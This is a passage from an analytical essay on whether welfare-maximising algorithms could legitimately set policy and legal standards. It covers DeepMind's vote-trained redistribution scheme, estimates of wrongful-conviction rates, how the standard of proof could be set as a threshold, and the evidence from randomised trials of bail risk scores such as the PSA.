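In *Beyond Transparency*, political theorist Zeynep Pamuk thinks that such explanations can still leave out the choice that matters most. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they could change to get their child back, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. The parents learn how to reverse the decision, but the state gains a great deal of control over how they live, and nobody has told them why the system should judge families by those factors. Publishing the model's technical details would not help the parents much, because they would need experts to interpret the details, and those experts often come from the company that built the model.

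Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole, using standards set through politics. They should explain why it optimises one measure and not another, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. The health ministry would therefore publish the table, say which column it based its decision on, and defend that choice to the poor region. Officials could do this without understanding every calculation behind the forecasts.

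### An AI trained to win votes

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to avoid choosing a welfare function themselves by letting people vote on the results. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game for four players with real money at stake. One player always received 10 coins per round, and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each depending on the group. Each player decided how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a set of rules then divided it among the players.

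Suppose the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and put in everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. Koster and colleagues compared three familiar ways to share it:

- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share, here 6.4 coins, whatever they put in. Players can therefore profit from others' contributions while making none.
- Libertarian: each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution, so the rich player receives 16 coins and the others 3.2 each.
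- Liberal egalitarian: shares depend on what fraction of their coins players put in. Here everyone gave everything, so each gets 6.4. The rich player has paid 10 for this, and in the experiments such players tended to hold back.

To find a more popular scheme, the researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then used these simulated players to train a second AI system, which adjusted its rules for sharing the fund to win as many of their votes as possible. New groups of people tested the resulting scheme, and the researchers used their choices in another round of training.

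The finished scheme resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. About 2,500 people then played ten rounds under this scheme and ten under one of the three rivals, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Alternative to the AI's scheme | Vote for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
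| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Scheme trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |

The last two rows come from separate groups. The scheme trained on selfish players favoured the poorer majority so heavily in unequal groups that the rich player stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. The human referees had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won, but they rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously. In the most unequal groups, the AI's scheme narrowly lost to the liberal egalitarian scheme with 47.4 per cent of the vote, a difference small enough to be chance.

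These results show that an AI system can find a rule that people, after trying it, prefer to alternatives, including ones that other people devised. That is useful evidence for a government choosing a policy, but it does not give the system a right to impose one. The researchers chose popularity as the objective without asking the players whether it was the right one, and the players could not propose schemes of their own. Almost half of those who compared the liberal egalitarian scheme with the AI's preferred the liberal egalitarian one. In a democracy, people on the losing side can campaign to change the law and remove those who made it, whereas the players had a single vote that affected only the last four rounds of a game.

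A system that maximises votes can also treat a minority badly. Given the three health plans, it would build the city hospital. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider it less acute in their game because the poorer players were never outnumbered. They suggest building in protections for minorities, as many legal systems do. They also deny that their results support "AI government" and want elected people to keep control of implementing policy.

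Later work involving several of the same researchers gave people a larger role. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked small groups in Britain to write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a joint statement, the members criticised it and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. People supplied the values and could object to the draft, although the model still determined how their disagreements were worded.

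### Fair in people's eyes

Researchers who ask whether people would accept a machine as a judge are also measuring popularity. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. People rated the human judge as fairer when everything else was the same. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand.

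A welfarist should care about this finding, because people who think a court is unfair may be less willing to obey it. But the experiments measured perceived legitimacy, which differs from the right to rule. A court could listen politely to every defendant and then secretly decide by drawing lots, and defendants who never found out might rate it highly. A machine hearing that raised the ratings would be no better if nothing the defendant said could change the verdict.

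Conversely, people can distrust a lawful and careful judge because of her accent or politics. A government can therefore use surveys to predict that a court will struggle to win obedience, but not to establish whether the court has authority. Writers on automated decisions often blur this distinction. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, a 2024 critique of that literature, finds that they mostly invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it.

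### Who set the objective?

Governments have begun to use AI to review their own rules. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported in *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* on a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office that President Trump had set up that January. An internal presentation proposed using the tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that no statute required, with the aim of eliminating half of the 200,000. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

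Officials in the executive branch chose both the test and the target. Voters had elected a president who promised to cut regulation, which gives the general aim some democratic backing, but Congress had not voted to remove half the rules. The test also had little to do with welfare. A safety rule that saved 100 lives a year would go on the list if Congress had allowed but not required it, while a useless rule that Congress had required would stay in force.

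The United States has also used AI to decide whom a policy should reach. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced "Catch and Revoke", under which an AI tool searched foreign students' social media posts for support for Hamas or other groups the government lists as terrorist. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The State Department chose what the tool should look for but did not explain how it worked or show the students the evidence against them. Without that information, the public could not tell whether the tool was finding supporters of terrorism or critics of a war.

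## Can the costs of legal errors be measured?

Courts know little about their own mistakes. A judge rarely learns afterwards whether the people she convicted were guilty. To choose a standard of proof by its results, a welfare maximiser would need to know how often courts convict innocent people and acquit guilty ones, how the standard affects people's conduct, and how bad each kind of error is.

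The threshold formula, C/(C + A), directly includes only the harm done by errors, where C is the harm of a false conviction and A the harm of a false acquittal. Changes in conduct matter because they make C and A larger or smaller. Error rates show whether courts are as accurate as they think. If judges who feel 95 per cent sure are right only 80 per cent of the time, they will convict in cases that should fail a threshold of 0.91.

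### Innocent people on death row

In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 per cent. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues call this figure silly in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014). It comes from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and drug possession. About 95 per cent of felony convictions follow a guilty plea, and hardly anyone reviews them afterwards.

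Gross and his colleagues studied death sentences because lawyers, judges and governors keep re-examining them. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death in American courts from 1973 to 2004, 117 were exonerated, or 1.6 per cent. The share who were innocent is probably higher, because some prisoners had only just arrived on death row and more than a third had been moved to prison sentences, usually life. Once prisoners no longer faced execution, their rate of exoneration fell to about an eighth of its previous level.

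The researchers corrected for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. Suppose 1,000 people are on death row. In the first decade 10 are exonerated, and at the end of it 490 others are moved to ordinary prisons. In the second decade 10 of the remaining 500 are exonerated. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 2 per cent. Survival analysis combines a 1 per cent chance in the first decade with a 2 per cent chance in the second, and gives about 3 per cent.

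For the real prisoners, the method gave an estimate of 4.1 per cent after 21 years, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. It assumes that people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. That is doubtful, because courts often commute sentences when they are unsure of guilt. Gross and colleagues therefore tried other assumptions. If prisoners moved to lesser sentences had twice the average chance of exoneration and executed prisoners had none, the estimate rises to 4.4 per cent. If a fifth of the exonerated were guilty, it falls to 3.3 per cent. The estimate is fairly solid, but it covers less than a tenth of 1 per cent of American prison sentences, and the researchers say it cannot be extended to other crimes. It also does not measure false acquittals, which nobody re-investigates as vigorously.

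### Guessing guilt from later fines

Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, estimate both kinds of mistake without knowing whether any particular defendant was guilty. They used 652,746 misdemeanour trials in Virginia, all decided by a judge without a jury. Each defendant had a previous arrest or conviction and faced one charge, for a traffic or violent offence. The judges convicted 72 per cent of the defendants.

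The method uses the fines each defendant received in later years. It assumes that people who later received very heavy fines were almost certainly guilty this time too. Any acquittals in that group are then mistakes, so if judges acquitted 18 in every 100, a guilty defendant in that group had about an 18 per cent chance of going free. Applying this figure to other guilty defendants also requires assuming that a guilty person's chance of acquittal doesn't depend on the fines he will get later.

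On this basis, Kanaya and Taylor put the chance of wrongful acquittal at about 18 per cent for traffic offences and between 32 and 42 per cent for violent ones. They checked this by looking at how the conviction rate rose with later fines. If nearly everyone above a certain level of fines is guilty, the rate should stop rising at that level, and it did. But the rate could also level off in a group where one defendant in ten was innocent, and the estimates would then be too high.

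This method does not work in reverse, with people who have no later fines treated as innocent and their convictions counted as mistakes, because many guilty people never get another fine and the conviction rate did not level off among people with the fewest later fines. Kanaya and Taylor instead found the level of later fines at which the conviction rate climbed fastest, and assumed that half the defendants at that level were guilty. Their conviction rate would then be midway between the rates for guilty and innocent people. For white men on traffic charges, the estimates imply that judges convicted 82 per cent of the guilty and about 73 per cent of defendants at that level, and so 64 per cent of the innocent.

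These estimates depend on the assumption that half of the defendants at the midpoint were guilty. If 80 per cent were guilty, the same figures would mean that judges convicted 37 per cent of the innocent. If 89 per cent were guilty, judges convicted almost none. Across all groups, the estimated chance that an innocent defendant is convicted runs from 40 to 70 per cent, and Kanaya and Taylor warn against relying on it. The results for black men on traffic charges are another reason for doubt. They give an innocent defendant a 70 per cent chance of conviction and a guilty one 82 per cent, so verdicts would depend little on guilt. Yet traffic cases often involve photographs, which should clear innocent drivers as well as catch guilty ones.

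The wrongful acquittal figures have weaknesses too. A defendant's manner in court or a gang tattoo might sway the judge and also be associated with later offending. Kanaya and Taylor control for earlier fines, which should capture some of this. They also show that their figures are upper limits if judges are more likely to convict people who will offend again. A conviction might also change how someone behaves afterwards. To test this, they used a Virginia court that assigns judges at random, so some defendants faced a harsher judge by chance. Conviction had no clear effect on later fines, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. No such test removes the problem that later fines come from the same police and courts. A driver whom officers keep stopping will get more fines, rightly or wrongly, and the method will count him as more likely to have been guilty of the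 original offence.

The 4 per cent from death row and the 40 to 70 per cent from Virginia measure different things. Gross and his colleagues estimate what share of convicted people are innocent, while Kanaya and Taylor estimate what share of innocent defendants are convicted. The first share also depends on how many defendants are guilty. Suppose a court tries 1,000 people and convicts half of the innocent and 80 per cent of the guilty. If 900 are guilty, 50 of its 770 convictions are false, or 6 per cent. If only 500 are guilty, 250 of 650 are false, or 38 per cent.

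### What people say about the two errors

Polls long seemed to show that Americans agreed with Blackstone that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free. The General Social Survey has asked since 1985 which error is worse, and about 74 per cent of respondents choose convicting the innocent. But the question gave people no way to call the errors equal. *Error Aversions and Due Process*, by the law professors Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell, added that option, and 61 per cent of its 12,000 respondents chose it. Another 25 per cent thought false convictions more harmful, and 14 per cent false acquittals.

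Some people choose a middle option because they have no opinion, but other questions gave similar results. Garrett and Mitchell asked respondents to divide 100 jury mistakes between false convictions and false acquittals. The most common answer was 50 of each, and the average was 39 false convictions and 61 false acquittals. Most people would also pay the same extra tax to reduce either error, and often that amount was nothing. On average, though, respondents offered about $69 a year more to reduce false convictions than to reduce false acquittals.

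Of these answers, only "equal" gives a ratio of C to A, and even that is hard to interpret. A false conviction can leave the real offender free, so anyone who took this into account and still called the errors equal would be giving no weight to the innocent prisoner's own suffering, which few respondents probably meant to do.

These attitudes affect verdicts. In one of the mock-jury studies that Garrett and Mitchell report, people who most wanted to avoid false acquittals convicted 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who saw the same evidence but most wanted to avoid false convictions. *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, describes their later work, in which a defence lawyer in a burglary case reminded mock jurors of Blackstone's ten-to-one principle. So far, the reminder has not made those inclined to convict any more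 reluctant. People's views of the errors also influenced whether they would pick a suspect out of a line-up, but not whether they would call the police about a stranger at a door. A legislature that reworded the standard of proof could not count on jurors to change their verdicts to match.

The answers also depend on whether people are asked before or after the mistakes happen. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, ran six preregistered experiments with 3,484 American adults. In the simplest, participants read that a policy would punish ten people who didn't deserve it and fail to punish ten others who did. They could prevent only one kind of mistake, and 60 per cent chose to prevent the failures to punish. Other participants read that the mistakes had already happened and that they could fix only one kind. Just 29 per cent chose to fix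 the failures to punish, and the rest chose to help the people wrongly punished. The pattern reversed for rewards, with people caring more about undeserved rewards beforehand and more about wrongly refused ones afterwards.

Each kind of mistake affected ten people, so the choice shows which one a participant thought worse. In the formula, a majority asked beforehand would set the threshold below 0.50, and a majority asked afterwards would set it above 0.50. Rude and Shaddy suggest that people who have already suffered an injustice are easier to picture, but in the experiment that tested this, vividness accounted for only about 5 per cent of the effect. Most of their scenarios concerned docked pay, insurance premiums and water fines, and people may think differently about prison and about mistakes that nobody can undo. Still, a legislature writes rules before anyone has suffered from them,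 and an appeal court sees the people who have, so an optimiser that took its weights from the public would need a rule for whether to use answers given before or after the error.

### Do false convictions encourage crime?

In standard economic theory, raising an innocent person's chance of conviction by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as raising a guilty person's chance of acquittal by one point, because either change reduces what people gain by obeying the law. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this by letting participants steal from one another while varying the chances that the innocent were punished and the guilty escaped punishment. Both errors increased theft, but punishing the innocent had the larger effect.

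Risk aversion can explain the difference. If two people each have $100 and one steals another $50, an $80 fine leaves the honest person with $20 and the thief with $70. The honest person therefore has more to fear from the same fine, so a higher risk of mistaken punishment makes honesty much less attractive. Rizzolli and Stanca had also considered loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains, but it played no significant role in the experiments.

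Other economists expect false convictions to weaken deterrence less. Henrik Lando argued in 2006 that convictions based on mistaken identity need not weaken it at all. If the police arrest the wrong man for a burglary, he could just as easily be someone who commits other burglaries, so staying honest does not change the risk of being arrested by mistake. In a model by Sarel (2020), judges give shorter sentences when the evidence is weak, as it tends to be against innocent people, so a false conviction reduces the incentive to stay honest by less.

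A legislature also can't reduce one type of error without affecting the other. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) say it chooses between lenient procedures, which convict few innocent people for each guilty one they free, and severe procedures, which put more weight on catching the guilty. Suppose stricter proof cuts an innocent person's chance of conviction from 5 to 4 per cent but raises a guilty person's chance of acquittal from 20 to 25 per cent. Crime would fall only if each percentage point of false conviction weakened deterrence more than five times as much as each point of false acquittal. Laboratory experiments in which students play for small sums can show which error affects the students more, but they are a poor guide to the size of that difference among burglars.

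### How far the threshold moves

If deterrence is left out, the probability of guilt required to convict depends heavily on how false convictions are weighed against false acquittals. The majority in Garrett and Mitchell's surveys weighed them equally, which gives a threshold of 0.50. Hale's ratio of five to one raises it to 0.83, Blackstone's ten to one to 0.91 and Franklin's hundred to one to 0.99. Someone who thinks a false acquittal is twice as bad as a false conviction would set it at 0.33.

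Deterrence changes the calculation again. In the table below, a false acquittal has a cost of 1, excluding its effect on crime, and a false conviction has a cost of either 1 or 10. The deterrence costs are invented because no one has measured them, but their pattern follows the three theories.

| Deterrence cost of each error | Threshold if the errors are otherwise equal | Threshold if a false conviction is otherwise ten times as bad |
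|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| False acquittal 5, false conviction 0 (Lando) | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 5 for both (standard theory) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| False acquittal 5, false conviction 10 (Rizzolli and Stanca) | 0.65 | 0.77 |

A court would convict the burglar, whose guilt is 80 per cent likely, in every row except the one where it follows Blackstone and ignores deterrence. Half the thresholds are above 0.64 and half are below, and the evidence so far does not rule out any row.

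The cost of punishment has the opposite effect. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) show that it can justify worrying more about false convictions than false acquittals, even if the two errors are equally bad in themselves, because an acquittal saves the cost of prison. If each error costs 10 and a prison term costs 4, a conviction must reduce the expected cost of error by at least 4 to be worthwhile, which raises the probability of guilt needed to convict from 0.50 to 0.70.

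Error rates matter because they show where most of the harm lies. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 defendants in Virginia were guilty. Kanaya and Taylor's ranges would then mean 144 to 336 wrongful acquittals and 80 to 140 wrongful convictions. If the two errors are equally bad, wrongful acquittals do more harm in total. If each wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, as Blackstone held, the convictions count as 800 to 1,400 acquittals and do far more harm.

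Even perfect figures of this kind would not be enough to decide whether a legislature should change the standard of proof, because they average easy and hard cases together. Requiring slightly weaker proof would change the verdict only for defendants near the borderline. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, convicting these defendants does more good than harm only if more than ten are guilty for each one who is innocent, and neither study estimates that ratio.

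### The same ignorance on both sides

A welfarist can reply that today's standards depend on the same unknown facts. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* concludes that there is no fully persuasive justification for preferring false acquittals to false convictions, and that several of the usual justifications rest on dubious factual claims. This is a fair reply to anyone who defends strict proof purely by its results, because they have not measured those results either.

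But the reply gives the welfarist no reason to move the standard in one direction rather than the other. It also has less force against Dworkin, because his ban on framing innocent people doesn't depend on crime statistics. The right he defends to a procedure that takes false convictions seriously does depend on some facts, since a state has to know whether a procedure protects the innocent before it can claim to have honoured that right.

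A maximiser can average over uncertainty about facts, such as how many burglaries a lower standard of proof would prevent, but averaging fails when the uncertainty is about how bad an injustice is. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to a false conviction being as bad as a false acquittal and to its being ten times as bad. If the machine fixes the cost of a false acquittal at 1, the average cost of a false conviction is 5.5 and the threshold for conviction is 0.85. If it fixes the cost of a false conviction at 1 instead, the average cost of a false acquittal is 0.55 and the threshold is 0.65. The thresholds differ only because of the arbitrary choice of unit.

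Courts today do not apply a single threshold. Garrett and Mitchell cite research in which people took "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean a probability of guilt anywhere from about 0.5 to certainty. This variation is unfair to defendants who draw a harsh jury, but it also means that no single wrong number is applied in every case. A machine would treat like cases alike, but it would repeat any mistake about C or A in all of them.

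### What would be worth measuring

The most useful fact would be how many borderline defendants are guilty. Random assignment of judges already helps to identify these defendants. In the Virginia court that Kanaya and Taylor used, moving a case from a fairly lenient judge to a fairly harsh one raised the chance of conviction by about 10 percentage points, so for roughly one defendant in ten, the verdict depended on which judge heard the case. If investigators could establish the truth in a random sample of such cases, for instance from stored DNA, a legislature would learn how many innocent people the courts convict for each extra guilty one. Few misdemeanours leave DNA, so this would work mainly for rape and some murders, in courts that assign judges at random and keep the samples.

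Staged trials could cover more kinds of crime. Stillwell (2025) proposes "placebo trials" as a thought experiment that might become a real method for finding jury error. If jurors heard staged cases in which the organisers knew who was guilty, researchers could count wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals directly and see how each changed with the jury's instructions. They would still have to guess how closely the staged cases resembled real ones.

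The best evidence on deterrence would come from places that changed their standard of proof while others did not. In 1970, *Winship* raised the standard for children in New York to the one already used in states such as Illinois. Comparing juvenile crime in the two states before and after the ruling would at least test whether stricter proof leads to more crime, although much else changed in those years.

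More computing power cannot replace this work. An AI system trained on millions of old case files would learn to predict verdicts, including mistaken ones, because the files record whom the courts convicted, not who was guilty.

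## Risk scores in bail and policing: what optimisation changed

Courts usually learn whether people released before trial came back for it, though they seldom learn whether the people they convicted were guilty. Software can learn from old records to predict who will come back, and many American judges now see such predictions when they decide whom to release after an arrest. Bail is therefore the closest real case to a court that acts on expected consequences. People held in jail at this stage have not had a trial, and the main reason for holding them is what they might do next.

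At a typical bail hearing, the judge can either release the arrested person on a promise to return or require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out. People who cannot pay may stay in jail. Some states tell judges to consider only the risk that someone will miss court, while others add the risk of a new crime.

### A score and a cut-off

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each on a scale from 1 to 6. It also flags people with a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

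*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the calculation a welfare maximiser would use. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining someone has an expected benefit of p and a cost of c, so a welfare maximiser would detain everyone whose p is above c. The table applies this rule to 1,000 invented defendants.

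| Risk of violent crime if released | Defendants | Crimes expected if all go free |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 |
| 15% | 300 | 45 |
| 5% | 600 | 30 |

With the cut-off at 30 per cent, the court jails 100 people and prevents 40 crimes. Lowering it to 10 per cent jails another 300 people and prevents another 45 crimes, about one for every seven people. Whether that is worth doing depends on c, which cannot be worked out from data about defendants. "High" risk on COMPAS, the score Sommerer criticised, means an 8 per cent chance of arrest for a violent crime. At that level of risk, a court would jail about twelve people to prevent one such arrest.

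This changes what a defendant can usefully argue. Correcting a mistake in his criminal record can change p, but proving that he did not commit the burglary he is accused of does not. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues also assume that every violent crime does the same harm and every detention has the same cost. They say that both assumptions can be relaxed, though individual costs are hard to estimate. Letting c vary from person to person would bring back the problem of the welfarist court, which protected the surgeon better than the unemployed man.

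### The New York simulation

The best-known case for using such predictions is "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on bail decisions in New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. Depending on the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, or the jailed population fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. Racial disparities also shrank. "Crime" here mostly meant missing a court date, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

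Any such simulation has to estimate how the people in jail would have behaved if released, which nobody knows. Suppose a judge jails a man because he threatened a witness in the corridor. A model based only on his file will predict his behaviour from that of released men with similar files, and will underestimate the danger.

Kleinberg and his colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict one releases 80, the researchers can use the model to pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. They know how all 90 behaved, so if the remaining 80 did better than the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge. But the comparison cannot test the release of people whom even lenient judges jail. For them, the simulation had to rely on the records of similar people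 who were released.

The study also let the model decide alone, which American courts have not done. Its finding that judges' predictions could be improved is still important, but the study has proved a poor guide to what courts would gain by giving judges a score.

### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The Intercept (2020) describes a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared because judges were "going back to their prior ways". Stevenson also found that missed court dates and new arrests rose slightly, whereas the New York simulation had suggested that more people could be released without such a rise.

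Virginia's judges, who see a risk score when they sentence people, also changed their sentences at first and later relied on the score less, according to a study discussed in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Following the score strictly would have sent fewer people to prison, but it would also have led to slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young. Judges seem to have had aims that the score left out, such as going easier on young defendants.

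Before-and-after comparisons like these can confuse the effect of a score with whatever else changed at the time. Randomised trials avoid this problem. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first such trial of a risk score in criminal justice. Staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the PSA for every new case from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019 but showed it to the court only if the case number was even. In early results, showing the score appeared to make decisions gentler for women and harsher for men with high scores.

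A second trial took place in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or any word from the defendant or a lawyer. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history the judge looked up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA. The table combines the paper's figures with those from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analysed interim data from Dane County.

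| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA disagreed, PSA hidden | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed, PSA shown | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| Which was usually harsher | PSA | Judge |

Showing judges the score reduced disagreement by only about six points in each place. In Utah, the PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases, but judges who saw this advice still required bail in more than 70 per cent of those cases.

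*Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research on judges and AI, finds no evidence in the existing studies that judges defer to risk scores, which critics often fear, and describes the scores' effect on decisions as very modest at most. Nearly all the good studies come from the United States and cover a handful of tools, so judges elsewhere might behave differently.

Larger changes have come with wider reforms. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) reports that New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, reduced their use of jail, and argues that such reforms can strengthen public safety. But the reforms ranged from a risk score to programmes that sent people to treatment instead of jail, so the results don't show how much the score contributed.

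### Why better advice did not mean less crime

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results from Dane County. Seeing the score changed some of the court's decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent were released without having to pay when the court saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when it did not. Yet the rate of new criminal activity was 28 per cent in the group with visible scores and 27 per cent in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not measurably change either.

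Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. One is that the PSA predicted poorly there, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave if released on a promise but behave if they had to pay, while the rest would do the same either way. If that is right, even a perfect machine choosing between these two options could change the behaviour of only that 5 per cent.

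A risk score cannot show whether setting bail would raise or lower a person's risk. Suppose two men each have a 30 per cent chance of arrest if released without bail. The first pays bail, and having money at stake cuts his chance to 10 per cent. The second cannot pay, loses his job while he is in jail and comes out with a 35 per cent chance. Both get the same score. Imai and colleagues therefore propose a "triage score", which compares what would happen under each decision. It could also include the cost of detention, and regret over jailing someone who would have done nothing wrong.

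The researchers have not built such a score, but they used the idea to test whether Utah's judges did better with the PSA than without it. The answer depended on how they weighted the outcomes. Judges who saw the PSA demanded bail less often, so the more harm the researchers attributed to bail, the more often those judges did better. The trial could not show how harmful bail is compared with a new crime, and the researchers leave that choice to decision-makers. Even with better data, they faced the same problem as the health ministry, which was how to choose a welfare function.

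In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA did not make decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the PSA or a language model would have made them less accurate. The New York simulation, which appears to contradict this, made a different comparison. Kleinberg's team trained its model on local data and compared it with judges who jailed the same number of people. The PSA uses a short list of facts and the same weights everywhere, and in Dane County its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. In cases where the judge did not see the PSA, it would have recommended cash bail 36.5 per cent of the time, while the judge required it 25.2 per cent of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's additional mistakes came mainly from recommending cash bail for people who would have behaved. A county could correct some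 of those mistakes by raising the cut-off for cash bail, without improving the predictions.

### One cut-off or equal errors

Using the same cut-off for everyone can still put much more of the burden on one group. If a court jails everyone with a risk above 30 per cent, and two groups of 100 defendants differ only in how many high-risk people they contain, the court will jail more people from the group with more high-risk defendants.

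| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 40% risk (all jailed) | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants with a 10% risk (all released) | 50 | 80 |
| Defendants who would not have offended | 75 | 84 |
| Of these, number jailed | 30 (40%) | 12 (14%) |

A harmless person in group A is almost three times as likely to go to jail as a harmless person in group B. To equalise the two rates without changing the number of people in jail, the court would have to release 14 high-risk people from group A and jail 14 low-risk people from group B. About 29 per cent of harmless people in each group would then be in jail. Each swap adds 0.3 expected crimes, so the 14 swaps would raise the expected total from 13 to about 17.

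Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The rule that prevents the most violent crime for a given number of detentions applies the same risk cut-off to everyone. Equalising detention rates across races, whether overall or among people who would not have offended, generally requires different cut-offs for different races. The two goals can conflict even when groups have the same average risk, if one group has more people at the highest risk levels.

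Researchers estimated how much safety would be lost by equalising detention rates between black and white defendants. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and assumed that the court would detain 30 per cent of them. A single risk-score cut-off detained 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent offence, it detained 32 per cent of black defendants and 14 per cent of white ones. Equalising the rates within this group raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 per cent compared with the single cut-off, and equalising the overall detention rates raised it by 9 per cent.

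Liang and Lu found a similar conflict between fairness rules and welfare in their example of patients and treatments, but here it is harder to say which option is fairer. Dworkin's principle of equal treatment seems to require a single cut-off, because it holds everyone to the same standard. But the principle also seems to forbid the disparity in Broward, where harmless black defendants faced more than twice the risk that harmless white defendants did.

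The increase in crime from dropping a single cut-off is also less certain than it looks from the mathematics, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues count only immediate effects. If people in group A stop reporting crimes because the courts keep jailing their harmless relatives, some of the safety gained by a single cut-off will disappear.

The records also show arrests, not crimes. If 20 per cent of released defendants in each of two districts commit a violent crime, but police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates will be 10 and 5 per cent. A court that used a score predicting these rates perfectly, with a cut-off of 8 per cent, would jail everyone from the first district and nobody from the second. The score would still pass the usual test of whether the same score corresponds to the same arrest rate in both groups. COMPAS passed that test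 in Broward, where about 60 per cent of people who scored seven were arrested again, whether they were black or white.

### Does the presumption of innocence cover people without a charge?

Police forces use similar forecasts before they accuse anyone. Most predict where crime will happen, and some rate individuals. Suppose two districts have the same number of burglaries, but last year the police happened to make 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. Software that divides patrols in proportion to past arrests will send 60 per cent of them to the first district. If arrests depend on how many officers are patrolling, the next year's figures will again be 60 and 40, and the forecast will appear correct.

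In *Applying the Presumption of Innocence to Policing with AI*, Blount argues that predictive policing can violate the European Convention on Human Rights. One objection is that Article 6 promises the presumption of innocence to "everyone charged with a criminal offence", and a person on a police risk list may never have been charged. Blount replies that the European Court of Human Rights has already extended the protection beyond the trial to keep it from becoming meaningless.

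Her argument is strongest for people a court has acquitted. Police records often show an arrest but not how the case ended, so software may count a man acquitted of burglary as a burglar. The European Court has held that officials may not treat acquitted people as guilty. In *Asan Rushiti v. Austria* (2000), the Austrian courts refused a man compensation after his acquittal because they still suspected him, and the Court found this incompatible with the presumption of innocence. An officer who stops someone because of a charge that failed in court is arguably doing something similar.

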